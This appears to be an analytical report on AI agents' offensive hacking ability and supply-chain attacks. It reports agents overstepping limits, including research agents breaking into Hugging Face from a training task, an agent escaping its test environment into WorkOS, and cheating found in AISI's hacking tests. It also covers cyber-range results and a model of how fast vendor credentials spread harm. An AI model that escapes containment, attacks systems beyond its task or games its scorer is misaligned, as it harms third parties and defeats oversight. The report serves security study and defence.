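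OpenAI argues that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the system with this incident in mind, which made the incident easier to catch. Also, only whoever runs the model can monitor its reasoning. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers but not the reasoning they wrote.

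It is also unclear how much Hugging Face's response did to stop the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's own report, dates the first action to 9 July and the last to the afternoon of 13 July, after the security team cut network access. But Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had already ended on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish, and that activity fell sharply afterwards. The attack may therefore have already been losing most of its agents when Hugging Face shut it out.

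The whole intrusion lasted about 108 hours, almost exactly as long as the Drift intruder spent in Cloudflare's Salesforce system. The Drift intruder was mostly inactive during that time, but the agents carried out roughly 17,600 actions at Hugging Face, most of them within a single day.

OpenAI says the agents attacked mainly to cheat by looking up solutions, while the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think they mostly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the correct answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. It did not, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI also describes this mistaken belief, so the two accounts overlap a good deal. Wijk and colleagues' explanation is more worrying for a company defending itself, because it would be hard to predict that an intruder might want to learn how a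 scorer works.

The report on the outside investigation describes its limits. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, which left out the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. Their only payment was free use of OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they made some editorial decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by their conclusions.

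Accounts also differ on how many others the agents affected. OpenAI reported that the agents had used an account at an unnamed storage service and a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal said the agents had not compromised its platform. The Next Web later reported that researchers had counted at least ten more sites that OpenAI had not disclosed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but called for "radical transparency", according to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in.

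### Test conditions and real attackers

Unlike many tests on simulated networks, the three cases involved live systems, real credentials and sometimes staff who responded. They differ in how the agents came to attack and in the role suppliers played.

| Case | What the agents had to do | Safeguards on the models | Part played by a supplier | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cathedral and Anthropic | Break into Anthropic | Not known | Vendors' software gave the agents a way in | Anthropic's monitoring, in part |
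| Claude and three organisations | Retrieve hidden information, with no limits on where to look | Safety training only | Irregular's test machines were online; one model published a package | Anthropic, up to three months later |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Exploit flaws in practice programs | Reduced | The victim was itself a supplier | Hugging Face, within days |

Only Cathedral's agents reached a company through its vendors' software, as the ConnectWise intruders did, and those agents stopped at one customer. No test has shown agents moving from one vendor to hundreds of its customers, and such a test would be hard to run lawfully.

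The loose instructions and missing safeguards make the Claude and OpenAI cases weak evidence about the agents that businesses use every day. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. OpenAI found that running its models with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software could cut their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The cases are much stronger evidence about deliberate attackers, because a criminal will also tell an agent to break in by any available means and can use a tool such as ARTEX to avoid any AI company's safeguards.

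The Hugging Face case is better evidence of what attackers may soon be able to do than of what most could do in July 2026. At that time, nobody outside OpenAI could use the research model involved, which the company had trained to be unusually persistent. Hundreds of copies worked on the problem for days, using more computing than most criminal groups could have afforded. But OpenAI expects other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable ability soon.

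McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, is more reassuring in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, and writes that both the OpenAI and the Anthropic incidents were mainly failures to contain a test and that long-established security basics still decide the outcome. The point about basics fits the organisations that Claude entered through weak passwords better than it fits Hugging Face, where the agents used previously unknown flaws that had no patch yet. Even so, the agents at Hugging Face started with exposed user credentials, and production credentials they found on one server helped them reach others.

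These cases don't show how often AI agents succeed when they attack real companies. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but most of the other runs presumably never left the practice environment, so they were not failed attacks on real companies. Cathedral has published one success, and testers have little reason to publicise failed attempts. The several days of failure against Anthropic's own software are known only because Anthropic mentioned them.

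## Experiments on simulated company networks

Testers can run the same attack many times on a simulated network and count how often it succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has done this with several networks of increasing difficulty. In April 2026 one model beat a small, weakly defended network in three out of ten attempts. By December two models had beaten AISI's hardest network in every run they completed. However, each network represents a single company, while an intruder who takes over a software vendor may reach hundreds of companies.

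### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a simulated network with machines, accounts and services for an agent to attack. AISI started with capture-the-flag exercises, like those Anthropic bought from Irregular. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that these exercises were too simple and unrealistic to judge advanced models, and represented defensive monitoring poorly. A model that does well on separate tasks may also fail at a long attack. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that can write code or analyse a network but fail when they have to sequence such tasks or recover from their own errors.

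In AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, the agent starts with access to a simulated company network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The planned route has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes as nine milestones. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent works without human help until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

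AISI counts the steps an agent completes, which separates an agent that got halfway from one that made no progress. The count is a less reliable measure of harm, because an intruder who completes 31 steps may still have no data. Agents can also reach a goal in ways the testers did not intend. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, so testers need to review what an agent did as well as its score.

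### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten runs and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the token limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

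Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a company that runs industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure doesn't show how skilled it is with industrial ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six runs out of ten and Cooling Tower in three out of ten. With so few runs, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

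These networks had no defenders or defensive tools, and agents were not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. Still, two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises.

AISI also measures progress with shorter tasks. It estimates the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than the trend predicted. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, so AISI needed harder tests to measure further progress.

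### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate Windows domains, for corporate work, management and research. The range's protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, security software on the machines, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Most importantly, AISI did not plant a way in, so it could not be sure one existed.

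The agents started on a machine connected to the network, with no login for the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research domain. AISI announced the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

| Reported | Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
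| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but an unrelated equipment fault cut it short. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Some headlines used a much shorter time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) led with the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost $50.

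Twelve successes out of twelve are good evidence that the model is reliable on this network. A model that succeeded only 80% of the time would have about a 7% chance of succeeding in all twelve runs. But every run used the same network, so there is much less evidence about how often the model would succeed on a different network.

The agents' methods matter at least as much as their score. According to AISI, both Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A prepared script could not do this, so the test is stronger evidence of machine judgement than anything investigators have published about the ConnectWise attack. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical"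 for hacking ability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can meet that threshold by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

Several conditions made the test easier than AISI intended or than a real attack would be. An error in setting up the network let the agents contact protected internal systems before they had broken into any of the outer machines, so they had less of the network to cross. In the next version, AISI plans to run separate tests for agents that start outside the network and agents that start with access inside it. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

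The agents in Zero Energy started inside the network, but this head start matters less for judging supply-chain compromises, because an intruder who arrives through a vendor starts there too. A vendor's access often also includes a working credential, which the agents did not have.

The lack of defenders matters more. Security software ran on the machines, but no person or AI investigated its alerts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test could not show whether a model would avoid detection or keep its access on a live network. The individual steps may have been fast, but the whole attack took a median of 15.4 hours, which would have given a security team most of a day to notice it.

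AISI also tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could make them do. Attackers who run downloadable models avoid such safeguards. AISI found in 2026 that two downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, downloadable models could match the Astra results in 2027, but AISI cautions that its finding does not predict whether downloadable models will repeat the recent jumps.

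AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might improve them. That reasonably describes the models' ability, but attackers might succeed less often against real companies, which may have people watching.

### A comparison with professional testers

Few studies have tested AI agents and professionals on the same network. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) did so on a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals, paid $2,000 each, looked for weaknesses for up to ten hours. The study also tested six existing agent systems and two versions of the researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to others. The professionals and agents all had accounts with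 a student's permissions.

The researchers gave each weakness points for technical complexity (TC) and for severity (W), and added them up over all of a participant's findings:

Total score = Σ (TC + W)

Severity points ranged from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical weakness. Participants earned more complexity points for exploiting a weakness than for only confirming it existed. The better version of ARTEMIS scored 95.2 and came second, behind one professional with 111.4. The other version scored 53.2, ahead of five of the ten professionals. Most of the existing agent systems did worse than most of the professionals, and three found nothing, including two that refused the task.

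The agents made more mistakes than the professionals did. Each version of ARTEMIS submitted 11 findings, and 82% of the better version's findings were valid, compared with 55% of the other's. Eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid findings. In one case ARTEMIS reported logging in with a default password, but the site had rejected the password and returned the agent to the login page. An attacker's agent that made such errors would waste time trying to use access it did not have, as Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign.

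The study's summary compares a cost of $18 an hour for an agent with $60 for a professional, but the $18 is for the version that came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional. These figures are probably out of date, as models have improved a good deal since then. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour.

After finding a weakness, the best professionals were more likely to pivot, using it to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. ARTEMIS was better at searching broadly, with up to eight agents working at once. One professional noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS immediately sent another agent to examine anything that looked promising. However, the scoring rewarded separate findings rather than how far participants got into the network, which may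 have encouraged ARTEMIS to move on.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that ten professionals were too few for reliable statistical tests. The university's IT staff also knew about the study and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked.

Later models are better at combining steps. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of its multi-stage scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, but neither model solved any at the highest level, "Elite".

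### Second organisations, cloud services and defenders

Zero Energy has no cloud sign-in system and no real users. AISI notes that such a network is unusual today because most organisations rely on cloud identity providers and managed services. Lin and colleagues put outside vendors and cloud providers off limits. Neither test therefore included the connections that the Drift and ConnectWise intruders used to reach their victims.

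In a simulation that AISI described in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This is evidence about how readily a model chooses such attacks. To learn how well they work, testers would also need to record how many simulated customers the model reached and what it could do in each customer's network.

AISI has also tested the separation between users of a shared cloud service, using its own research platform. A mistake in how the platform separated users allowed an ordinary user to reach other users' data. One model found the whole route for less than £150. The result is relevant to vendors of shared services, who rely on similar separation between customers, but it comes from one mistake on one organisation's platform, which AISI has since fixed. The project also showed a limit of automated testing. When models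 reviewed the platform's source code, they produced so many reports that AISI's most experienced engineers had to pick out the important ones, and this method took more human time than any other.

In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Ho tested four models on simulations of a SaaS application and a water-treatment plant to see whether agents could find weaknesses without disrupting a business. That is a different question from whether agents could reach the vendor's customers.

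Researchers agree that tests need active defenders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends including them, and AISI said in April that it would build ranges with monitoring and real-time response. RAND also saw one model save time and money by continuing an attack from where a different model had stopped. This suggests that a useful test of a supply-chain compromise would have the customer remove the vendor's stolen credential but miss a change the intruder made.

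The consultancy Booz Allen measures how far a model gets through a live Windows network with and without starting credentials. It bases the score on network and machine records rather than the model's own account. The difference between the two scores would show how much a stolen credential helps an agent. A fuller test of vendor access would need several simulated customers with different permissions and data, and staff who could revoke the vendor's credential during the attack. It could show whether an agent adapts to each customer, and whether a warning from one customer reaches the others in time.

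### From one network to a vendor's customers

To reach a vendor's customers, an intruder must first find the systems or credentials the vendor uses to serve them. Zero Energy is fairly good evidence that agents can do this kind of work when nobody responds to alerts. The agents took control of a protected part of a company's network, and a vendor's update system or store of customer credentials would be a similar target.

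An intruder often needs less skill to move from a vendor to its customer, because the vendor's access already works. Few tests include a second organisation, but this gap therefore matters less for that step than for what the intruder does afterwards.

Success on a range is most relevant where the vendor's access leads to the customer's own computers, as it did with SolarWinds and Kaseya, because the intruder then has a network to explore, like the agents in AISI's tests. An agent that is good at breaking into Windows servers might have little use for that skill in a Microsoft 365 tenant, although it could still look for other applications with broader permissions.

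The cost of attacking Zero Energy supports the idea that agents could ease attackers' shortage of labour. At $168 each, attacks on 1,500 businesses, the upper limit for Kaseya's downstream victims, would cost about $250,000, less than 1% of the $70 million that the gang demanded. The cost might be lower for small businesses, which probably have weaker defences than Zero Energy. However, the estimate assumes that the attacker can get a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards.

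Attacking every customer would also make discovery more likely, which a test with one victim can't measure. If each customer independently had only a 1% chance of noticing the intruder, an attack on 300 customers would have a 95% chance of being noticed by at least one. One alert can be enough to expose the intruder, as FireEye's was in the SolarWinds case. Agents might reduce this risk by working more quietly, but those in Zero Energy had little reason to try because nobody was there to respond.

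## How fast intrusions spread and how much time defenders have

An alert from one customer protects a vendor's other customers only if someone revokes the intruder's access before the intruder reaches them. Verizon, Mandiant and CrowdStrike publish yearly figures on how intruders get in and how quickly they move. Most of these figures describe events inside one organisation, so working out how fast an attack can spread from a vendor to hundreds of customers requires looking at individual cases.

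### Breaches that involve a third party

Third parties played some part in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), which summarises the company's yearly Data Breach Investigations Report. The share was 30% in the previous edition and 15% in the one before that, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Almost a hundred organisations contributed cases, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers. The cases date from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025, a period that includes the Drift thefts but ends almost a year before the ConnectWise attack. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. If intruders signed in to a customer's tenant and nobody could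 establish what they read, Verizon would not count the case as a breach.

The 48% includes much more than breaches in which an intruder used a vendor's access. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* lists what Verizon counts: flaws in a vendor's product, break-ins at a vendor that stores the victim's data, and break-ins at a vendor from which the intruder moves into the victim's own systems. Product flaws include both SolarWinds' tampered updates and ordinary bugs that a customer was slow to patch. Over the same year, the share of known first entries that exploited a flaw rose from 20% to 31%, so exploited flaws may well account for much of the increase in third-party breaches.

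The share also varies by industry, from 32% in healthcare to 61% in manufacturing. Verizon warns that reporting rules and sample sizes can produce such differences. Year-to-year changes need similar caution because contributors submit the cases they happened to handle, not a random sample.

### From entry to discovery

CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. It calls this a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of entry, according to SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026).

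The average breakout time covers only criminal intrusions, so it leaves out state groups such as Storm-0940. It presumably also leaves out intruders who never got beyond the first machine, since they have no breakout time, which would make intruders as a whole look faster than they are. Breakout also refers to movement within one company's network, and an intruder who holds a vendor's credential can go straight to the next customer without spreading through the first one's network.

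*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders in Mandiant's 2025 investigations spent a median of 14 days in a network before anyone detected them, up from 11 the year before. The median for this "dwell time" was 122 days for espionage, and also for North Koreans who had got themselves hired as IT workers. Mandiant attributes the overall rise largely to these long cases, so the rise is poor evidence that companies got worse at catching ordinary criminals. In fact, victims were the first to find the evidence in 52% of the investigations, up from 43% in 2024.

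Mandiant's figures come from more than 500,000 hours of investigation, but only at organisations that discovered an intrusion and had Mandiant investigate it. They leave out undiscovered intrusions, which may be the longest. Investigators also can't always tell when an intrusion began, because many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, and Kutscher mentions malware that stayed in place for nearly 400.

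CrowdStrike and Mandiant looked at different victims, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give the defenders' typical delay. But even if the true breakout time were ten times as long and the true dwell time a tenth as long, intruders would still typically move to a second system within five hours and stay undetected for more than a day.

Some criminals specialise in getting into networks and pass their access to a second group, which may then deploy ransomware. Mandiant found that the median time between entry and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in, so the drop comes from a new business arrangement and doesn't require anyone to work faster. The pattern appeared in only 9% of the 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's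 *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

The two firms differ on how much AI contributed to the speed of attacks in 2025. CrowdStrike announced an 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks and said that AI was accelerating attackers. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year AI directly caused breaches, and that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and system failures. Both could be right, since an attacker can use AI in an intrusion that would have succeeded without it. The figures predate the strongest models of 2026, so they are better used as a baseline for judging those models.

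### How long exposed credentials last

Verizon also tracked how quickly third parties fixed weaknesses in their cloud accounts. Only 23% of these organisations fully fixed accounts where the second login step was missing or badly set up, although they dealt with half of these findings within a month. Half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions remained after almost eight months. An intruder might use these weaknesses, but most of them probably never led to a theft.

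The best figure for leaked credentials comes from Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report. According to Security Management, it found that organisations took a median of 94 days to deal with secrets exposed in GitHub repositories. The figure covers only secrets that somebody found. An organisation that doesn't know a key has leaked may leave it working for years, as Gainsight's customers did with their old tokens.

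Organisations act faster once they detect misuse. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens 12 days after the first known theft, and Salesforce revoked Gainsight's tokens about three days after the intruders began using them. ConnectWise acted about two days after the first suspicious activity. These times are a better guide than the 94 days to how long an intruder can keep using a vendor's access, but they come from a handful of cases in which someone noticed the misuse.

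### A model of reach and revocation

Suppose that a vendor's credential opens N customers' systems, that the intruder can handle r customers an hour, and that T hours pass between the intruder's first use of the credential and its revocation. The number of customers affected is then at most the smaller of N and rT:

Customers affected ≤ min(N, rT)

An intruder takes N/r hours to go through the whole list, so revocation protects someone only if it happens before then. T includes the time the vendor takes to notice the intruder, work out what is happening and act, so a vendor that can cancel a credential in one second may still have a T of several days.

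The result depends on what counts as handling a customer. If one sign-in attempt is enough, an intruder working at Microsoft's figure of 2,900 attempts a minute would get through the about 2,250 customers in the ConnectWise case in 47 seconds. No security team could revoke the credential in time to protect many of them.

The intruders probably moved much more slowly. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) reports Huntress's findings that the sign-ins Huntress had confirmed took place between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC on 15 October, and that the intruders switched tenants every few seconds. If they tried all 2,250 tenants in those 141 minutes, they averaged one every 3.8 seconds, or 16 a minute, which fits Huntress's description. The rate of 2,900 a minute would then apply only to the earlier password guessing. However, Microsoft may have counted sign-ins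 outside those hours.

Huntress raised its count of confirmed tenants from 162 to 173 within the same period, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *UNC7017 Uses Compromised ConnectWise Credential*. (The group named in that title belongs to a separate case, according to the article.) Jonathan Semon of Huntress thought the order and spacing of the sign-ins pointed to a script working through a list. The script didn't have to wait a few seconds between tenants, so a vendor can't count on the next intruder being as slow.

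For deeper intrusion, r = w/h, where w is the number of people or agents working in parallel and h is the number of hours each needs per customer. The only public guide to h is Microsoft's figure of less than three hours for Storm-0940's faster attacks.

If each customer takes three hours, one person working eight hours a day could finish about five in two days. Twenty agents working without a break could finish 320 in the same time, slightly more than the 300 or so sign-ins that Huntress saw apparently succeed. If the intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, the median Mandiant reports, a single agent could finish 112.

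The formula gives an upper limit, which is too high for short times. If twenty agents each take three hours per intrusion, r is 6.7 customers per hour. If the vendor revokes the credential after one hour, the formula allows for six customers, but no agent would have finished, even if there were a thousand of them. Extra agents let an intruder attack more customers at once, but they don't shorten any one intrusion unless the work can be split up.

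The table applies the model to ConnectWise and counts only completed intrusions. It assumes twenty agents and, for deeper intrusion, 300 customers whose tenants the credential opens. It includes a ten-minute column because three hours may be much too long.

| Time until revocation | Sign-ins at 2,900 a minute | Sign-ins at 16 a minute | Deeper intrusions at three hours each | Deeper intrusions at ten minutes each |
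|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2,250 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 2,250 | 160 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 hour | 2,250 | 960 | 0 | 120 |
| 6 hours | 2,250 | 2,250 | 40 | 300 |
| 48 hours | 2,250 | 2,250 | 300 | 300 |

Faster revocation can therefore prevent most of the deeper intrusions but may not prevent the sign-ins. Cutting the delay from two days to six hours would have made a large difference if the attacker spent three hours on each customer, but none if the attacker spent ten minutes.

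The shorter time is plausible here. In the wider campaign, Storm-0940 had to find its own way into each organisation, and the three hours include that work. With ConnectWise's credential, the intruders already had access, and according to Capstone Technologies Group, Microsoft believes they probably used highly privileged permissions that customers had granted earlier. Changing a tenant's settings might then take minutes or less. The attack may have started more slowly, however, because IntelFusions reports that a ConnectWise application gained greater powers in one customer's tenant at 03:44, about two and a half hours before the main series of sign-ins. Perhaps the intruders tried their method on one customer first, in which case an alarm there could have protected nearly all the others.

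Revoking a credential does not necessarily cancel the access tokens it has already produced, which last about an hour. An intruder who signs in everywhere in the first minute could therefore keep access for most of an hour after even a very fast revocation. Revocation also does not remove any credentials the intruder has added in a customer's tenant, so for that customer T ends only when someone finds and removes them.

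### Reaction times in worm research

Researchers worked on a similar problem in the early 2000s, when worms spread between computers by exploiting flaws in them. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time*, studied Code Red, a worm that searched the internet at random for vulnerable web servers in July 2001. They described its growth with an equation in which a is the share of vulnerable machines already infected and K is the number of others that each infected machine finds per hour at the start:

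da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

Growth is exponential at first and slows as the worm runs out of machines to infect. For Code Red, K was about 1.8, so infections initially doubled every 23 minutes and took hours to reach most of the vulnerable machines. The worm spent much of that time searching for them. Staniford and his colleagues calculated that a worm that started with a partial list of targets could infect most vulnerable machines in about 15 minutes, and that one with a nearly complete list could do so in under 30 seconds, leaving people no chance to respond.

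The Slammer worm soon showed that such speeds were realistic, even without a list. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore, Paxson and colleagues found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, simulated a worm like Code Red spreading among 360,000 vulnerable machines to find how quickly a defence would have to react to keep infections below 1% after a day. A defence that blocked infected machines by address had to block each one within about 20 minutes of its infection. One that filtered out the worm's code everywhere could start about two hours after the outbreak began. These limits are generous because they assume that the whole internet takes part. For faster worms, the time available shrank to minutes or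 less, and the defence had to cover nearly all the paths between networks.

The difference between 20 minutes and two hours arose because filtering could stop every copy of the worm after one discovery, while address blocking required a new action for each victim. Revoking a vendor's credential resembles filtering because it closes the route to every customer at once. Searching tenants for credentials that an intruder has added is more like address blocking, since someone has to repeat it for each customer. Unlike the worm researchers, a vendor controls the credential, so it doesn't have to persuade thousands of network operators to cooperate.

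An attack with a vendor's credential also normally grows linearly. Code Red's victims attacked other machines, so in the early stages each hour of delay multiplied the number of infections by about six. A backup customer's tenant does not normally attack other tenants, so at 16 sign-ins a minute, each hour of delay lets the intruder into about 960 more customers' tenants until the list runs out. Growth can become exponential if the intruder finds credentials for other organisations in the stolen data, as could have happened with the keys in Cloudflare's support records.

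But the intruder doesn't need the slow search that gave people time to react to Code Red. The vendor's records or the intruder's list already contain the targets, and the credential works on many of them at the first attempt. In this respect the ConnectWise attack was closer to the worm with a complete list than to Code Red, although its sign-ins apparently took two hours rather than 30 seconds.

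### Work that agents can speed up

In the model, AI agents increase w, reduce h, or both, mainly in stages where an intruder used to have to stop and think.

Microsoft describes an attack on a single organisation by a group it calls Storm-2949, which wanted data from the organisation's main cloud application. The group's first attempts to get in failed. It then broke into several related applications, found that they did not give it the access it wanted, and turned to a store of passwords and keys. There it needed only four minutes to change the access settings and read dozens of secrets. An AI agent would have saved little time on that step and more on the failed attempts and changes of plan, which took judgement but no outside help.

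Business of Tech's *The Intruder Left A Report* (2026) describes a 2026 ransomware attack in which a person used AI models and a set of agents to explore a victim's systems, steal credentials, misuse cloud services and demand payment in under ten hours. Unit 42, which investigated the attack, said a human crew would take about two weeks. If that comparison is fair, agents could cut about 97% of the time a human crew spends on work, rest and coordination. This is only one case, and the two weeks are a benchmark for human crews rather than a measurement of the same attack done by hand.

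Sorting stolen credentials, as after the Shai-Hulud and Drift thefts, is probably limited by labour too. None of this requires new kinds of attack. Verizon found that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware work it examined involved uncommon techniques, so attackers were mainly using AI for familiar tasks. That evidence predates the models that beat AISI's hardest network. Newer agents may also speed up the search for unknown flaws, which used to need scarce experts.

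### Stages that wait on something else

Attackers cannot complete some stages of an intrusion until another person acts. Storm-2949 got its first access by persuading employees to approve login requests, apparently by posing as IT support. Deception by telephone was the second most common way into the organisations that Mandiant investigated in 2025, at 11% of intrusions. Agents could call many employees at once, which raises the chance that one will believe them, but someone still has to answer and be fooled. In extortion, attackers also have to wait for the victim to decide whether to pay, and 69% of the ransomware victims in Verizon's data did not pay.

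An attacker who tampers with a vendor's software must wait for customers to install it. SolarWinds' customers updated on their own schedules, and an agent in the vendor's network could not have made them update sooner. Where updates install automatically, the wait may last only minutes, as Grafana Labs found when its servers ran the TanStack worm.

Stealing a large amount of data takes time. Storm-2949 used a script to copy files from cloud storage over several days, and had to change its method of access as conditions changed. More agents could handle those changes, but the network and the service's limits would still restrict how fast data can leave. Text is much smaller, so the Drift intruder needed only about three minutes to take all of Cloudflare's support requests.

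Espionage groups often wait on purpose, so their median of 122 days probably reflects a wish to keep collecting information as much as a lack of staff. Agents would let them watch more victims at once, but a group that wants to stay hidden has little reason to hurry. Storm-0940 seems to have given up that caution in October 2026, so defenders can't assume that a state group will be slow.

Unlike all these delays, a missing permission may block an attacker indefinitely. Storm-2949 tried to add a credential to an application so that it could return later, but the account it had taken over lacked the necessary rights. It also tried to read secrets through one of the organisation's machines, but the machine had no permission to open them. An agent would have met the same refusals sooner and moved on to something else, perhaps successfully, but repeating either attempt faster would not have made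 it work.

An intruder with a backup vendor's credential meets few of these obstacles, because customers have already approved the access. The intruder only has to decide what to take or change, which agents can do quickly, and copy the data. The next attack of this kind may therefore take less than the three hours per customer, and a vendor that plans to revoke a credential within an hour could still be too late for many of its customers.

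## Limits on vendor access that are set in advance

If an intruder can reach hundreds of customers before a vendor revokes one credential, customers need limits that work before anyone notices the attack. For example, a customer can withhold a permission or accept a vendor's token only from certain addresses. The attacker's speed then matters much less. But every limit has drawbacks in ordinary use, and some fail against an intruder who is patient or already deep inside the vendor's systems.

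An accident in October 2026 gives some idea of what an AI agent can do without such limits. WorkOS, the login company whose breach Arghire listed as "AI-linked", has since traced it to a security researcher who was testing agents with ARTEX. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), one agent escaped from its test environment and got into an internal WorkOS tool. The researcher supplied timestamps and request details, and an independent forensics firm matched them to WorkOS's logs. These matching records are much better evidence that an agent broke in than Arghire's label.

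The tool combined customer records with excerpts from sales calls and support discussions. WorkOS had mistakenly left it open to the internet, and it accepted a predictable credential meant only for programmers' own machines. It also had no rate limit to cap how many records one user could request in a given time. The agent first got in on 25 October and copied records in bulk on 30 October. An employee noticed the unusual load only after the copying had ended. WorkOS blamed slow detection and three missing limits, which it could have set in advance.

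A rate limit is the most direct answer to machine speed, because it applies equally to a person, a script and an agent. But it has to be close to the integration's normal usage. Salesforce's limits did not stop the Drift intruder from quickly exporting the text of all Cloudflare's support records.

### Permissions and unused connections

Cloudflare explained that it used Drift to let visitors to its website get in touch, but the stolen credential also gave access to the text of its support cases. A chat tool may need to open a new case, but it hardly needs to export all the old ones. With narrower permissions, the intruder would probably have got much less, however fast they worked. Missing permissions blocked Storm-2949 in this way.

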